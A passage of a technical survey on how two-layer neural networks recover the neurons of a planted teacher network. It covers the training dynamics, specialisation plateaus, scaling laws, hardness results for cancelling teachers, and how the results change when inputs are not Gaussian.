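*On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2021) had already used a dual certificate to prove that gradient descent on a finite training set recovers the teacher. Its teacher is simpler, with perpendicular neurons and positive output weights, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The training method penalises the sum of strengths directly, and each neuron's step size depends on its length. For a small penalty λ and a polynomial number of examples, the best solution has exactly M distinct directions, which differ from the teacher's by amounts proportional to λ.

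Gradient descent reaches this solution in two phases. In the first, the student's neurons barely change direction, and training selects those that started near the right directions. In the second, the objective converges exponentially fast, whereas without a penalty it follows an inverse-cube law.

The width must be exponential in d because the neurons barely turn in the first phase, so their random initialisation must already cover every direction. The theorem also requires a width of at least a constant times exp(1/α²)/α, where α is the step size. For α = 0.1 this factor is about 10⁴⁴. Zhou and Ge replaced the exponential dependence on d with one on r by first moving the neurons into the teacher's subspace.

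Far fewer neurons were enough in experiments. Akiyama and Suzuki trained students on 100 examples from a five-neuron teacher with five input dimensions. A 100-neuron student learned the function well, while a five-neuron student got stuck.

### Comparing several students

A practical alternative is to remove the surplus neurons after training. *Expand-and-Cluster* does this by comparing several wide students of the same teacher. Near zero loss, each student contains approximate copies of every teacher neuron, plus redundant neurons whose contributions cancel or add up to a constant or linear function. The copies point in the same directions in every student, while the redundant neurons' directions usually vary.

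The method first increases the width until students reach almost zero loss, then trains a set of students of that width from different random starts. It pools their first-layer weight vectors and clusters similar ones. It keeps a cluster if it is large compared with the number of students and its members point in nearly the same direction. The method then replaces each of these clusters with one neuron, taken from the student with the lowest loss, and fits any missing linear function by regression. For deeper networks, it repeats the procedure layer by layer. A final round of training adjusts all the weights of the small network.

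The main test used 150 synthetic teachers with 2 to 8 neurons and 2 to 32 input dimensions. Many of the neurons had parallel kinks, which makes these teachers harder to learn than random ones. With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers, and for 111 of those it also found the exact number of neurons. For one four-neuron teacher, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero loss, while students at least twice as wide let the method reconstruct the teacher exactly. Most failures involved teachers with many neurons per input dimension, for which even wide students trained too slowly to reach a low enough loss.

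*Expand-and-Cluster* also recovered networks trained to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10. The table gives results for teachers with 64 hidden neurons and students four times as wide. It converts the average cosine distance between recovered and true neurons into an angle.

| Images | Activation | Recovered size ÷ true size | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|
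| MNIST | ReLU | 1.12 | 1.7° |
| MNIST | softplus | 1.08 | 1.0° |
| FashionMNIST | softplus | 1.28 | 3.1° |
| CIFAR10 | ReLU | 1.92 | 4.0° |
| CIFAR10 | softplus | 1.06 | 9.6° |

The directions are mostly accurate, but the estimated number of neurons can be badly wrong, and in one case was nearly twice the true number. Recovery worked about as well when the students were trained on FashionMNIST images labelled by a teacher trained on MNIST. For a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the method found at most four extra neurons in any layer.

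These tests show that neuron recovery does not require Gaussian inputs or random teacher weights. They still have a planted teacher, because the students learned from the numerical outputs of a small network rather than from the original image labels. Those outputs contain no noise, and the students had to fit them almost perfectly. The computation needed to reach such a low loss is the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

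### When the student starts to fit noise

With noisy labels, fitting the training data almost perfectly can destroy recovery. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated when this happens. The target is a single-index model with a linear part, and the labels include Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. The student is (1/K) Σₖ aₖσ(wₖ · x), with unit-length wₖ, and gradient flow reuses the same n examples throughout. In most of their examples n = 0.3Kd, so the student has about three parameters per example.

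If the output weights start at order one, training has three stages:

- At times of order one, the neurons align with v. Training and test error fall together.
- Between then and times of order K, the training error falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant.
- From times of order K onwards, the output weights grow to order √K and the training error falls to zero. The test error rises, and the overlap with v shrinks to order 1/√K.

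Montanari and Urbani call the last stage "feature unlearning". The student ends with the test error of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data, so it loses the advantage it gained by finding v. The order is the reverse of that in noiseless phase retrieval, where the student overfits before it generalises.

The delay occurs because the output weights grow slowly. If their average size is A, the correlation between the student's outputs and n random noise values is at most about A√(d/n). When n is proportional to Kd, this is of order A/√K, so the student cannot fit the noise until A reaches order τ√K. Early in training A is of order one, and after the student has learned the direction, A grows by only about t/K.

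A student whose output weights start at order √K can fit noise much earlier. It first learns the best linear approximation to the target by moving its neurons very slightly. The neurons then move a long way, but only perpendicular to v, which helps fit the noise without reducing the test error. Starting with small output weights therefore leaves time to stop training after the student learns the direction v and before it overfits.

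Only part of this account has a rigorous proof. The calculation replaces the error on each example, as a function of the weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. Its results agree well with simulations of real two-layer networks trained by SGD. For bounded, sufficiently smooth activation functions, Montanari and Urbani also prove that the gap between test and training error is at most of order (1 + t)²/√K, which rules out overfitting until times of order K^(1/4). For K = 10,000, this bound rules out overfitting only up to times of order 10, while the calculation predicts overfitting at times of order 10,000.

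They conclude that larger networks overfit later, but they compare networks at fixed n/(Kd). A network with twice as many neurons therefore also trains on twice as many examples, so the result does not show that adding neurons delays overfitting on a fixed data set.

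## Teachers with many neurons: specialisation, scaling laws and hardness

Most of the teachers discussed so far have a small, fixed number of neurons while the input dimension grows. Modelling a task that depends on thousands of features requires a much wider teacher. In 1995 the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla found a way to track several neurons at once during training, and the newer theories of wide teachers start from their method.

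### Equations for the overlaps

Saad and Solla considered one-pass SGD on a two-layer network whose output weights all stay at one. Let e = S(x) − y be the error on the current example. A training step moves neuron k by

−(η/d) e σ′(wₖ · x) x.

The dot product of this step with a teacher neuron vᵢ is the change in Rₖᵢ = wₖ · vᵢ. Averaging over inputs, and measuring time t as the number of examples divided by d, gives

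dRₖᵢ/dt = −η E[e σ′(wₖ · x)(vᵢ · x)].

Apart from label noise, everything inside the average depends on x only through its projections onto the weight vectors, so the average, like the population loss, is a function of the dot products alone. The dot products between student neurons, wₖ · wₗ, obey a similar equation with an extra term η² E[e² σ′(wₖ · x) σ′(wₗ · x)], which comes from the noise in single-example gradients. Together the equations are closed, meaning that they involve the weights only through these dot products, which physicists call order parameters.

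The solutions usually show a fast initial fall in the loss, then a long plateau on which every student neuron has about the same overlap with every teacher neuron. Saad and Solla traced this plateau to an unstable fixed point of the equations, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt recount. Identical student neurons receive identical gradients, so the neurons separate only if small differences between them grow. If these differences start at about 1/√d and grow like exp(ct), they reach order one at time ln(d)/(2c). The plateau therefore lasts for on the order of d log d examples. The student neurons then specialise, meaning that each turns towards one teacher neuron, and the loss drops sharply.

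### A wider student and noisy labels

Saad and Solla mainly studied students the same size as the teacher. Goldt and colleagues extended their equations to wider students and found that the effect of the extra neurons depends on which layers are trained.

With noiseless labels, the error of a sigmoidal student with K ≥ M tends to zero. With label noise of standard deviation τ and only the first layer training, half the average squared error settles at about

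ητ²/(2π) · (K − M + M/√3)

for small η. Each matched neuron contributes 1/√3 to the bracket and each surplus neuron contributes 1. A five-neuron student of a two-neuron teacher therefore ends with 3.6 times the error of a two-neuron student. The surplus neurons have nothing to learn, but every noisy label still moves them. Lowering the learning rate reduces the error at the price of more examples. Even with η = 1/K, the error rose with the number of surplus neurons before it levelled off.

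ReLU students behaved the same way in simulations, although their neurons did not match teacher neurons one-to-one. Linear students, which cannot specialise, also got worse with width, so specialisation is not the cause.

Training the output weights as well reverses the result for sigmoidal students. Several student neurons then align with the same teacher neuron, and their output weights add up to its output weight, so the student averages several noisy estimates of that neuron. For a single teacher neuron with output weight b, the error is about ητ²b²/(2√3πK), which falls as the student widens. For ReLU and linear students, the error stays constant with width. Better solutions exist, and SGD would stay at one if it started there, but it does not reach one from small random weights.

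### When the teacher is as wide as the input

Tracking overlaps, the dot products between neurons' weight vectors, simplifies the analysis when there are few neurons. With 1,000 teacher neurons, 1,000 student neurons and 1,000 input dimensions, there are a million student-teacher overlaps and half a million between student neurons. Tracking them is then no simpler than tracking the student's first-layer weights, of which there are only a million.

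Zhou, Barbier and Goldt track the distribution of the overlaps instead. In their model the student and teacher have the same width K, which grows in proportion to d. The teacher's weights are Gaussian, its labels have no noise, and every output weight stays at 1/√K. For two networks A and B with neurons aᵢ and bⱼ of length about one, let

Qₚ(A, B) = (1/K) Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)ᵖ.

The population loss is then exactly

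L = Σₚ sₚ [Qₚ(T, T) − 2Qₚ(S, T) + Qₚ(S, S)],

where sₚ is the contribution of degree p to the average of σ². The degree-one term compares the sums of the two networks' neurons, and the student fits it in about d/η steps. The degree-two term compares the matrices Σwᵢwᵢᵀ and Σvᵢvᵢᵀ and takes about d²/η steps.

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt obtain closed equations for the quadratic stage by assuming that the overlaps are jointly Gaussian, so that the first two moments, Q₁ and Q₂, determine all the others. The equations match the loss down to zero for a purely quadratic activation, but only up to a plateau for ReLU, ELU (a smoothed ReLU) and tanh.

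On the plateau, the student has matched the teacher's sum and matrix, but its neurons can still rotate among themselves, as in a quadratic network. Each individual overlap is still only about 1/√d. Recovering the teacher's subspace provides little information here, because a teacher with at least d random neurons spans the whole input space.

The plateau loss is 2(s₃ + s₄ + …). Half of it comes from the part of the teacher that the student has not learned, and the other half from the student's higher-degree output, which is unrelated to the teacher's and acts as noise. For the ReLU with K = d, this loss is 0.023, or about 5% of the variance of the labels, so a student can explain 95% of the variance without having found any of the teacher's neurons.

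### How long specialisation takes

Let r be the lowest degree above two that the activation function contains. It is 3 for tanh and ELU, and 4 for the ReLU. Once the lower degrees match, the pull of a teacher neuron on a student neuron with overlap m raises m per step by about

2rη sᵣ mʳ⁻¹ / (Kd).

This is the same weak pull as for a single neuron with information exponent r, with an extra factor of 1/K because each neuron supplies only a small part of the output. The best of a student neuron's K random overlaps starts at about √(2 log K/K). At a fixed learning rate, growing from there to order one takes about

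K^(1 + r/2) / [η sᵣ (log K)^((r−2)/2)]

steps. Gradient noise eventually forces η down by a factor of about (log K/K)^((r−2)/2), and the number of examples becomes

Kʳ / (log K)^(r−2).

The logarithm appears because the best overlap starts high by chance. The table gives the values of both formulas for K = d = 1,000, omitting constants such as sᵣ. For the same K and d, and again omitting constants, the linear part needs 10³ examples and the quadratic part 10⁶.

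| Activation | r | Examples at a fixed learning rate | Examples with the rate reduced for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, ELU | 3 | 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
| ReLU | 4 | 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

In simulations with K = d up to 560 and η = 0.1, the onset of specialisation followed the fixed-rate formula for r from 3 to 6. These runs therefore did not test the steeper law, Kʳ, which is predicted for larger networks.

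Zhou, Barbier and Goldt offer an explanation for why noise mattered so little. Much of the noise comes from the linear and quadratic parts of the activation function, and it pushes the student away from the teacher's sum and matrix. The student relearns both in about d² steps, which corrects most of this error long before specialisation. For the ReLU, they estimate that this "quadratic shielding" allows a learning rate about 75 times larger. The shielding does not change the power of K.

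Specialisation can also fail with ReLU neurons. Above degree one, the ReLU has only even-degree terms, so student neurons are pulled towards −v as strongly as towards v. Some end up pointing the wrong way and cannot compensate because the output weights are fixed. The loss then stays positive, much as in Safran and Shamir's six-neuron example. Students with tanh or ELU activations align correctly.

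The whole account is a scaling estimate, with no proof that the Gaussian assumption holds during training. It also leaves out surplus neurons, trainable output weights and repeated use of the data. Reusing data lowers the relevant exponent for single-index targets, but whether it does so here is an open question.

### The best achievable error

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated the lowest error that any method can reach when the width is proportional to d and the number of examples n to d². This helps separate the difficulty of the problem itself from the difficulty added by SGD. The lowest error is that of a Bayes-optimal student, which is given the teacher's architecture and the distributions of the teacher's weights and noise. It averages its predictions over all possible weights according to their probability given the data.

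Even this student goes through the same two phases. Below a critical value of n/d², it learns only the teacher's linear and quadratic parts. Above that value, it also aligns with individual neurons, starting with those with the largest output weights. The data therefore contain enough information to recover the neurons once n is of order d², which is comparable to the number of weights. For K = d = 1,000, that is about a million examples, compared with ten million or more for one-pass SGD in the table.

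Barbier and colleagues argue that, for many teachers, using that information to specialise takes a time exponential in d at this sample size. When the teacher's output weights took discrete values, the algorithms they tested, including the Adam optimiser and Monte Carlo sampling, got trapped in solutions without specialisation. Teachers whose output weights are all equal belong to this discrete class. One-pass SGD may therefore need its extra examples to finish in a reasonable time.

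In this limit, the optimal error is the same whether the student knows the K output weights or has to learn them, because they are negligible in number compared with the Kd first-layer weights. The large effect of training both layers that Goldt and colleagues found comes from SGD.

The calculation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from physics. Its central assumption, that the outputs of the teacher and of typical students are jointly Gaussian, agreed well with simulations in 300 dimensions.

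### Smooth loss curves from abrupt steps

In large language models, the loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law in the amount of data and the size of the model. Theories of hidden directions predict plateaus and sudden drops. The two are compatible if a teacher has many neurons of different strengths, because many small drops at different times can add up to a curve that looks smooth.

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, proved this for a quadratic teacher with perpendicular directions whose strengths decay as λⱼ = j^(−α). The earlier formula for quadratic networks gives the timing. A component of strength μ that starts at about 1/d needs a time of about ln(d)/(4μ) to emerge, so direction j appears at a time proportional to jᵅ. By time t, in units of order log d, the student has learned the first t^(1/α) directions. The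 squared strengths of the rest add up to a constant times t^(−(2α−1)/α). A student with K neurons can hold only K directions, which adds a second term. For α > 1/2 the loss is

t^(−(2α−1)/α) + K^(−(2α−1)),

up to constants. With strengths 1/j it falls as 1/t until it reaches a floor of about 1/K.

The steps are abrupt only in very high dimensions. For d = 10,000, the earlier formula implies that a component takes about half as long to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value as it took to emerge. This gradual rise makes the curve even smoother.

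The theorem measures recovery by how much of each teacher direction lies in the student's subspace, because the square activation determines the neurons only up to rotation. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* obtains the same kind of smooth law for even activation functions with an information exponent above two, where each step is the recovery of an individual neuron.

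Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, ask how fast the error can fall with the number of examples. Their targets are sums of M even functions, each of a different hidden direction, with strengths j^(−γ) and noisy labels. Direction j becomes detectable when n reaches about j^(2γ) d, because a direction with half the strength has a quarter of the signal power. If γ > 1/2, the best possible error in recovering the directions, each weighted by its squared strength, falls as

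(n/d)^(−1 + 1/(2γ))

while new directions keep appearing. It falls as Md/n once all M are detectable. In their simulations with ten directions and γ = 1, the change came at about 100 examples per dimension, as the theory predicts.

The next table compares the two results for strengths 1/j, ignoring constants. The loss column includes only the contribution of directions the student has not yet learned, for a teacher with very many neurons.

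| Directions found | Loss left | Training time, quadratic student | Examples per dimension, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 100 | 10,000 |

In the quadratic model the loss is inversely proportional to training time and therefore, under one-pass SGD, to the number of examples. In the hierarchical model the error falls more slowly, as the inverse square root of the number of examples. This difference does not mean that SGD beats the optimum, because the theorem for SGD assumes noiseless labels and a step size so small that training uses d times a power of log d examples. In the limit of large d, that many examples make any fixed number of directions detectable, so only training time limits the student.

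Defilippis and colleagues reach the optimal rate by computing leading eigenvectors from half the data and fitting the output weights on the other half. They interpret the eigenvector step as the early phase of gradient descent with a suitable loss, but this interpretation is weaker than a result about ordinary training. The rate also depends on the link function. If the link function's noise sensitivity exponent is two, as for He₄, the best known efficient method needs about j^(4γ) d examples to detect direction j, and the exponent of the error halves.

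These models explain how abrupt learning can produce a smooth curve, but the power law comes from the assumed strengths. With equal strengths, the quadratic teacher gives a single sharp drop.

### Teachers whose signs cancel

All these results use teachers with perpendicular or random neurons. A natural objection is that two-layer teachers in general are intractable, and for a large class of algorithms this is true. Take a teacher with four neurons and output weights of both signs:

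T(x) = [x₁ + x₂]₊ + [−x₁ − x₂]₊ − [x₁ − x₂]₊ − [−x₁ + x₂]₊ = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|.

Each neuron has a constant and a linear part, but these cancel in the sum. Flipping the sign of either x₁ or x₂ alone flips the sign of T. The label is therefore uncorrelated with any function that involves only one of the two coordinates. As with a parity, finding just one of the relevant coordinates does not help predict the label.

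In 2020 Surbhi Goel and colleagues used a larger version of this construction. Choose an even number m of coordinates, and give the teacher one neuron for each of the 2ᵐ patterns of signs on them. Let each output weight be the product of the signs in the pattern. All Hermite components below degree m then cancel, and teachers built on different sets of coordinates are uncorrelated. The counting argument for parities carries over to correlational queries, which are statistical queries that multiply the label by a function of the input. At a fixed tolerance the number of queries grows as dᵐ. Since the teacher has M = 2ᵐ neurons, this is

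d^(log₂ M).

With 16 neurons in 10,000 dimensions there are already 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of coordinates to choose from.

Another arrangement needs only two hidden directions. It places M neurons at equal angles around a circle in one hidden plane and alternates their output signs. For suitable M, the terms of every degree below M/2 cancel. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that such a plane is hard to find with correlational queries, even approximately. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) summarises the resulting bound as ruling out any correlational algorithm that learns all M-neuron ReLU networks in time d^(o(M)). The exponent must therefore grow at least in proportion to M, which is far worse than log M. Correlational algorithms include gradient descent on the squared loss.

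But these teachers are hard only for methods that use the labels without transforming them. The ReLU teacher on the circle doubles its output when the input doubles, so its squared label is larger, on average, for inputs with large components in the hidden plane. The squared label therefore has a quadratic part that identifies the plane, however many neurons cancel in the label itself. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* cites a 2022 algorithm outside the correlational class that runs in time polynomial in d for general networks with one hidden layer. The obstacle is more serious for networks with two hidden layers. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that no statistical-query algorithm, correlational or not, learns these in polynomial time, even with noiseless labels.

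### Why perpendicular neurons are easier

The average square of the teacher's degree-k part is

sₖ Σᵢⱼ bᵢbⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)ᵏ.

Alternating signs on a circle make this sum vanish for every k from 1 up to M/2. If the neurons are perpendicular, only the terms with i = j remain for k ≥ 1, so the sum is Σbᵢ² whatever the signs. If the output weights are all positive, every term is non-negative for even k, so the terms cannot cancel at those degrees. Random neurons in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and their signs are not arranged to cancel the sum so exactly. The polynomial estimate of Zhou, Barbier and Goldt for random teachers is therefore compatible with a worst-case bound that grows exponentially with width.

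Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, give a full training guarantee for such a teacher. Its M neurons are perpendicular to one another and have output weight one, and the activation function is even, such as |z|. The student starts from weights of ordinary size and trains by gradient flow with weight decay on a fixed set of examples.

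The student learns the average label first, after a time of about 1/M, then the subspace after a time of order one, and then the individual neurons after a time of about M, all up to logarithmic factors. For σ(z) = |z| and M = 20, the average squared label is about 262. The mean accounts for 255 of this, the quadratic part for 6.4, and the higher-degree terms, which are the only ones that identify the individual neurons, for 0.9.

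The student's output is large from the beginning, so its neurons compete, whereas from a small start each would grow independently according to its overlap with the teacher. Once the student fits the average label, the total squared length of its weights is nearly fixed, and one part can grow only if another shrinks. Let p be the squared length in the teacher's subspace, as a fraction of its target, and q the squared length outside it. Both have the same base growth rate, but p has an extra rate κ(1 − p), where κ is a positive constant, so the ratio q/p shrinks at the rate κ(1 − p). This competition first moves weight from irrelevant directions into the teacher's subspace, and later from unaligned neurons to aligned ones.

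Weight decay keeps p slightly below one, so the extra rate never vanishes and q decays exponentially. Without weight decay, q would shrink only as 1/t. The algorithm switches weight decay off at the end to remove the small error it causes.

The guarantee needs at least d³ student neurons and about d^(3+ε) examples, for a small ε. Zhou, Xu and colleagues do not consider these bounds optimal. The proof also modifies the gradient flow during a short interval and requires M to lie in a narrow range between two powers of log d. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, that range is empty for every d below e^1,000,000. Ordinary gradient descent nevertheless went through the same stages in an experiment with 100 dimensions, 20 teacher neurons, 250 student neurons and 50,000 examples.

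## What the analyses assume about the inputs

Nearly every result so far averages over inputs whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with equal variance. In real inputs such as photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and a few directions in pixel space, including overall brightness, vary far more than the rest. Whether a result carries over to such inputs depends on which properties of the Gaussian distribution its proof uses.

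### What the Gaussian distribution supplies

Isotropic Gaussian inputs have rotational symmetry, so the population loss can depend on the weight vectors only through their lengths and the angles between them. To see what happens without this symmetry, take a student neuron (w · x)² and a teacher neuron (v · x)², with w and v of length one. Let the coordinates of x be independent, with mean zero, variance one and fourth moment q. Expanding the square gives

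L = 4(1 − m²) + (q − 3) Σᵢ (wᵢ² − vᵢ²)².

For Gaussian inputs, q is 3 and the loss depends only on the overlap m. If each coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability, q is 1, and the loss also depends on how the two vectors lie relative to the coordinate axes. For example, if the teacher points along the first axis, its label x₁² is always 1. A student neuron along any other axis also always outputs 1, so the loss is zero even though the overlap is zero.

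The Hermite polynomials are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, so the loss splits by degree, and the lowest degree in the link function determines the strength of the gradient toward the teacher's direction at a random start. Under other distributions the degrees mix. For example, if the inputs are ±1 and the teacher lies along an axis, z³ equals z, so the link z³ − 3z reduces to −2z. This link has information exponent three for Gaussian inputs, but for ±1 inputs the target is linear, and at most about d examples are needed to find the direction. The information exponent therefore depends on both the link function and the input distribution.

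Gaussian inputs also make v · x independent of every component of x perpendicular to v. The label then contains no information about those components, and they average out of the gradient. The average of yx therefore lies along v, which Bruna and Hsu derive from an identity called Stein's lemma.

Skewed inputs can produce a false signal about the planted direction v, even when their coordinates are independent. If each coordinate has third moment s and the label is y = (v · x)² − 1, the average of yxᵢ is s vᵢ². The average of yx then points along the vector of squared entries of v, which can be almost perpendicular to v if the entries of v have mixed signs. For Gaussian inputs, s is zero, so the false signal disappears.

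Some of the results require only part of this structure. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, treat any rotationally symmetric input distribution, replacing the Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, show that SGD with a known link function can also find the direction for some inputs without this symmetry. According to Bruna and Hsu's summary, this result requires the one-dimensional projections of the inputs to be within about 1/√d of Gaussian and the information exponent to be at most two.

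### When other inputs behave like Gaussian ones

In the ±1 examples, the trouble came from a teacher that lay along an axis. If all the entries of w and v are about 1/√d in size, the extra sum in the loss is only of order 1/d. Gheissari and Jagannath prove a general result of this kind for one-pass SGD. It has four main conditions:

- The input coordinates are independent, have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian ones they replace, and have enough finite moments. The inputs may also come from several classes with different means.
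- No entry of the teacher's weight vectors or the student's initial weight vectors is much larger than 1/√d.
- The loss is smooth. This excludes the ReLU but allows a smoothed ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh.
- The number of neurons is fixed, the learning rate is proportional to 1/d, and the number of steps is proportional to d.

As d grows, the lengths and overlaps then follow the same differential equations as for Gaussian inputs, because w · x is a sum of many small independent terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Most of the proof shows that training keeps the weights spread over many coordinates.

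Gheissari and Jagannath show that the second condition matters. They start a student neuron along the first axis, with the target (v · x)² and a spread-out v. For Gaussian inputs, the average gradient at first shortens the neuron. For inputs with entries ±1, the neuron outputs 1 on every example and the average label is also 1, so the average gradient along the neuron is zero. The neuron's length therefore changes differently for the two kinds of input, except possibly at one learning rate. The equivalence can also fail for sparse teachers, as it did for the teacher along an axis.

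A second failure affects ordinary random starts. Gheissari and Jagannath consider the link (z³ − 3z) + (z² − 1), with skewed inputs and a teacher whose entries are all equal. The error in the central limit theorem is about 1/√d, and so is the pull of the quadratic part at a random start, because that pull is proportional to the overlap. Skewness therefore changes the early motion about as much as the signal does, although its effect vanishes once the overlap is of order one.

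The universality theorem covers the descent after weak recovery better than the search before it. One-pass SGD uses most of its samples near a random start, and when the information exponent is two or more, this search takes longer than order d steps. For such targets, the limiting equations start at zero overlap and stay there. The theorem also assumes independent input coordinates, which Gheissari and Jagannath call essential to their argument, so it does not apply to photographs.

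### Unequal variances

The simplest correlated inputs are Gaussian with a covariance matrix C that is not a multiple of the identity. Rotating the coordinates makes C diagonal, so the analysis depends on the variance in each direction and how the teacher's weights align with those directions.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 directions have variance 1 and the other 9,900 have variance 0.01. The first 100 then supply about half of the total variance of 199, so a random neuron's output depends on them far more than their number suggests. At a random start, the correlation between w · x and v · x is typically about 0.07 if the teacher lies among these directions and about 0.007 if it lies among the low-variance ones, compared with 0.01 if all the variances were equal.

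Braun, Ha and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, work out what this means for a single ReLU neuron trained by plain one-pass SGD on the correlation loss. Let ρ be the correlation between w · x and v · x, and ρ₀ its initial value. For a bounded link with information exponent k ≥ 3 and a positive ρ₀, the neuron reaches a fixed correlation after slightly more than

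(tr C / vᵀCv) · ρ₀^(−2(k−2))

examples, ignoring constants. For k = 1 only the first factor remains, and for k = 2 the square of ln ρ₀ multiplies it. With equal variances, the formula for k ≥ 3 gives the familiar dᵏ⁻¹. The table applies these formulas to the two-scale example.

| k | Equal variances | Teacher in a high-variance direction | Teacher in a low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10⁴ |
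| 2 | 2 × 10⁵ | 1,400 | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁴ | 4 × 10⁸ |

Aligning the teacher with the high-variance directions lowers the upper bound on the number of examples needed for k = 3 by a factor of 2,500, while misalignment raises it fourfold. When the teacher is aligned, the inputs behave as if they had about 200 dimensions instead of 10,000, and for k = 1 and 2 the neuron needs fewer examples than there are input coordinates. Braun and colleagues also prove a lower bound for correlational queries, but it grows more slowly with k, so the two bounds do not match.

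The neuron adapts to the covariance without an estimate of it. Braun and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 result on spherical training, which keeps w at length one. Spherical training can fail when the variances are unequal, unless it is modified to use the covariance. Many earlier theorems on single-index targets analyse spherical training, so they do not carry over to unequal variances without changes.

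### Why a plain gradient step can point the wrong way

With covariance C, Stein's lemma puts the average of yx along Cv, which is v with its high-variance components enlarged. The single large step that finds the teacher's direction for isotropic inputs therefore finds a distorted version of it. In Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, the overlap between the learned direction and a random v tends, when examples far outnumber dimensions, to

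(tr C / d) / √(tr C² / d).

This equals one only if all the variances are equal. It is 0.20 in the two-scale example, however many examples the step uses. The distortion is much milder in their own simulations, where half the directions have variance 1 + ε and half have 1 − ε. The formula then gives 1/√(1 + ε²), which is 0.89 for ε = 0.5 and never falls below 0.71.

Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the covariance matrix corrects its direction, since C⁻¹Cv = v. The optimiser KFAC rescales, or preconditions, each layer's gradient using matrices estimated from the data, and for the first layer one of these is the covariance of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that one step of a simplified KFAC gives the same direction as ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The overlap between this direction and v tends to one as the number of examples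 per dimension grows and the penalty shrinks. Adam rescales each weight separately, so it cannot in general undo correlations between inputs, and it helped only a little in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Normalising the inputs changes what the network recovers. If C is the covariance of x and x̃ = C^(−1/2)x has equal variances, then v · x = (C^(1/2)v) · x̃, so a student trained on x̃ learns C^(1/2)v instead of v. The student predicts well on data with the same covariance, but the direction it learned is wrong for data with a different one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a linear network that had to find an 8-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional input space. With batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network, the training loss converged but the subspace was wrong. KFAC reduced the loss and found the correct subspace.

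Braun and colleagues' success with plain SGD is compatible with this failure, partly because the two papers measure recovery differently. In the two-scale example with a random teacher, a neuron along Cv has an overlap of only 0.20 with v, but its input Cv · x has a correlation of 0.72 with v · x. The low-variance components of v make up 99% of its squared length but only about half the variance of v · x. A neuron can therefore help predict the teacher's output even when its weights are a poor estimate of the teacher's weights.

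### Correlated hidden variables

Correlations within the inputs can also make a difficult direction easy to find. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) studies a classification task in which one class is isotropic Gaussian noise. In the other class, one hidden variable adds variance along a direction u, and a second, equal to +1 or −1, lies along another direction v. The inputs are rescaled along v so that both classes have the same variance in that direction. If the two hidden variables are independent, the covariance matrix reveals u but not v, which shows up only in fourth-order statistics.

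A single neuron trained by one-pass SGD finds u with about d log² d examples. With small learning rates, it needs at least on the order of d³ examples to find v. If the two hidden variables are positively correlated, for example because the one along v is the sign of the one along u, then about d log² d examples are enough to find both u and v. For d = 10,000, this reduces the number of examples needed to find v from about 10¹² to just under a million.

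The loss explains the difference. Let α be the neuron's overlap with u and β its overlap with v. While both are small, the loss is a constant minus

c₁α² + c₂αβ + c₃β⁴,

where c₁ and c₃ are positive and c₂ is positive only if the hidden variables are positively correlated. The pull towards v is c₂α + 4c₃β³. At a random start with both overlaps at 0.01, the first term is 0.01c₂ and the second only 0.000004c₃. The correlation thus lowers the effective information exponent along v from four to two. The mechanism resembles a staircase target, where one direction helps to find the next, but here the link between the directions is in the inputs.

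The theorem requires α and β to start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. When the signs differ, the mixed term pushes both towards zero. This problem did not arise in Bardone and Goldt's simulations of a 512-neuron network, presumably because some neurons always start with matching signs.

Although the correlation makes v visible in the covariance matrix, the network also uses the fourth-order statistics. Bardone and Goldt tested this by evaluating the trained network on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the original inputs. The losses on the Gaussian and original test sets separated after about 10,000 steps, compared with more than a million when the hidden variables were independent, so the network had started to use the non-Gaussian structure much earlier.

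Real images look more like the correlated case. When Bardone and Goldt trained the same network on CIFAR10, the test loss fell smoothly, without the long plateaus that independent hidden variables produce. They also cite experiments in which removing all statistics beyond the covariance from the CIFAR10 training images lowered the test accuracy of several modern architectures by up to 65%. A purely Gaussian model of images therefore leaves out much of the information these networks use.

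### Inputs generated from fewer variables

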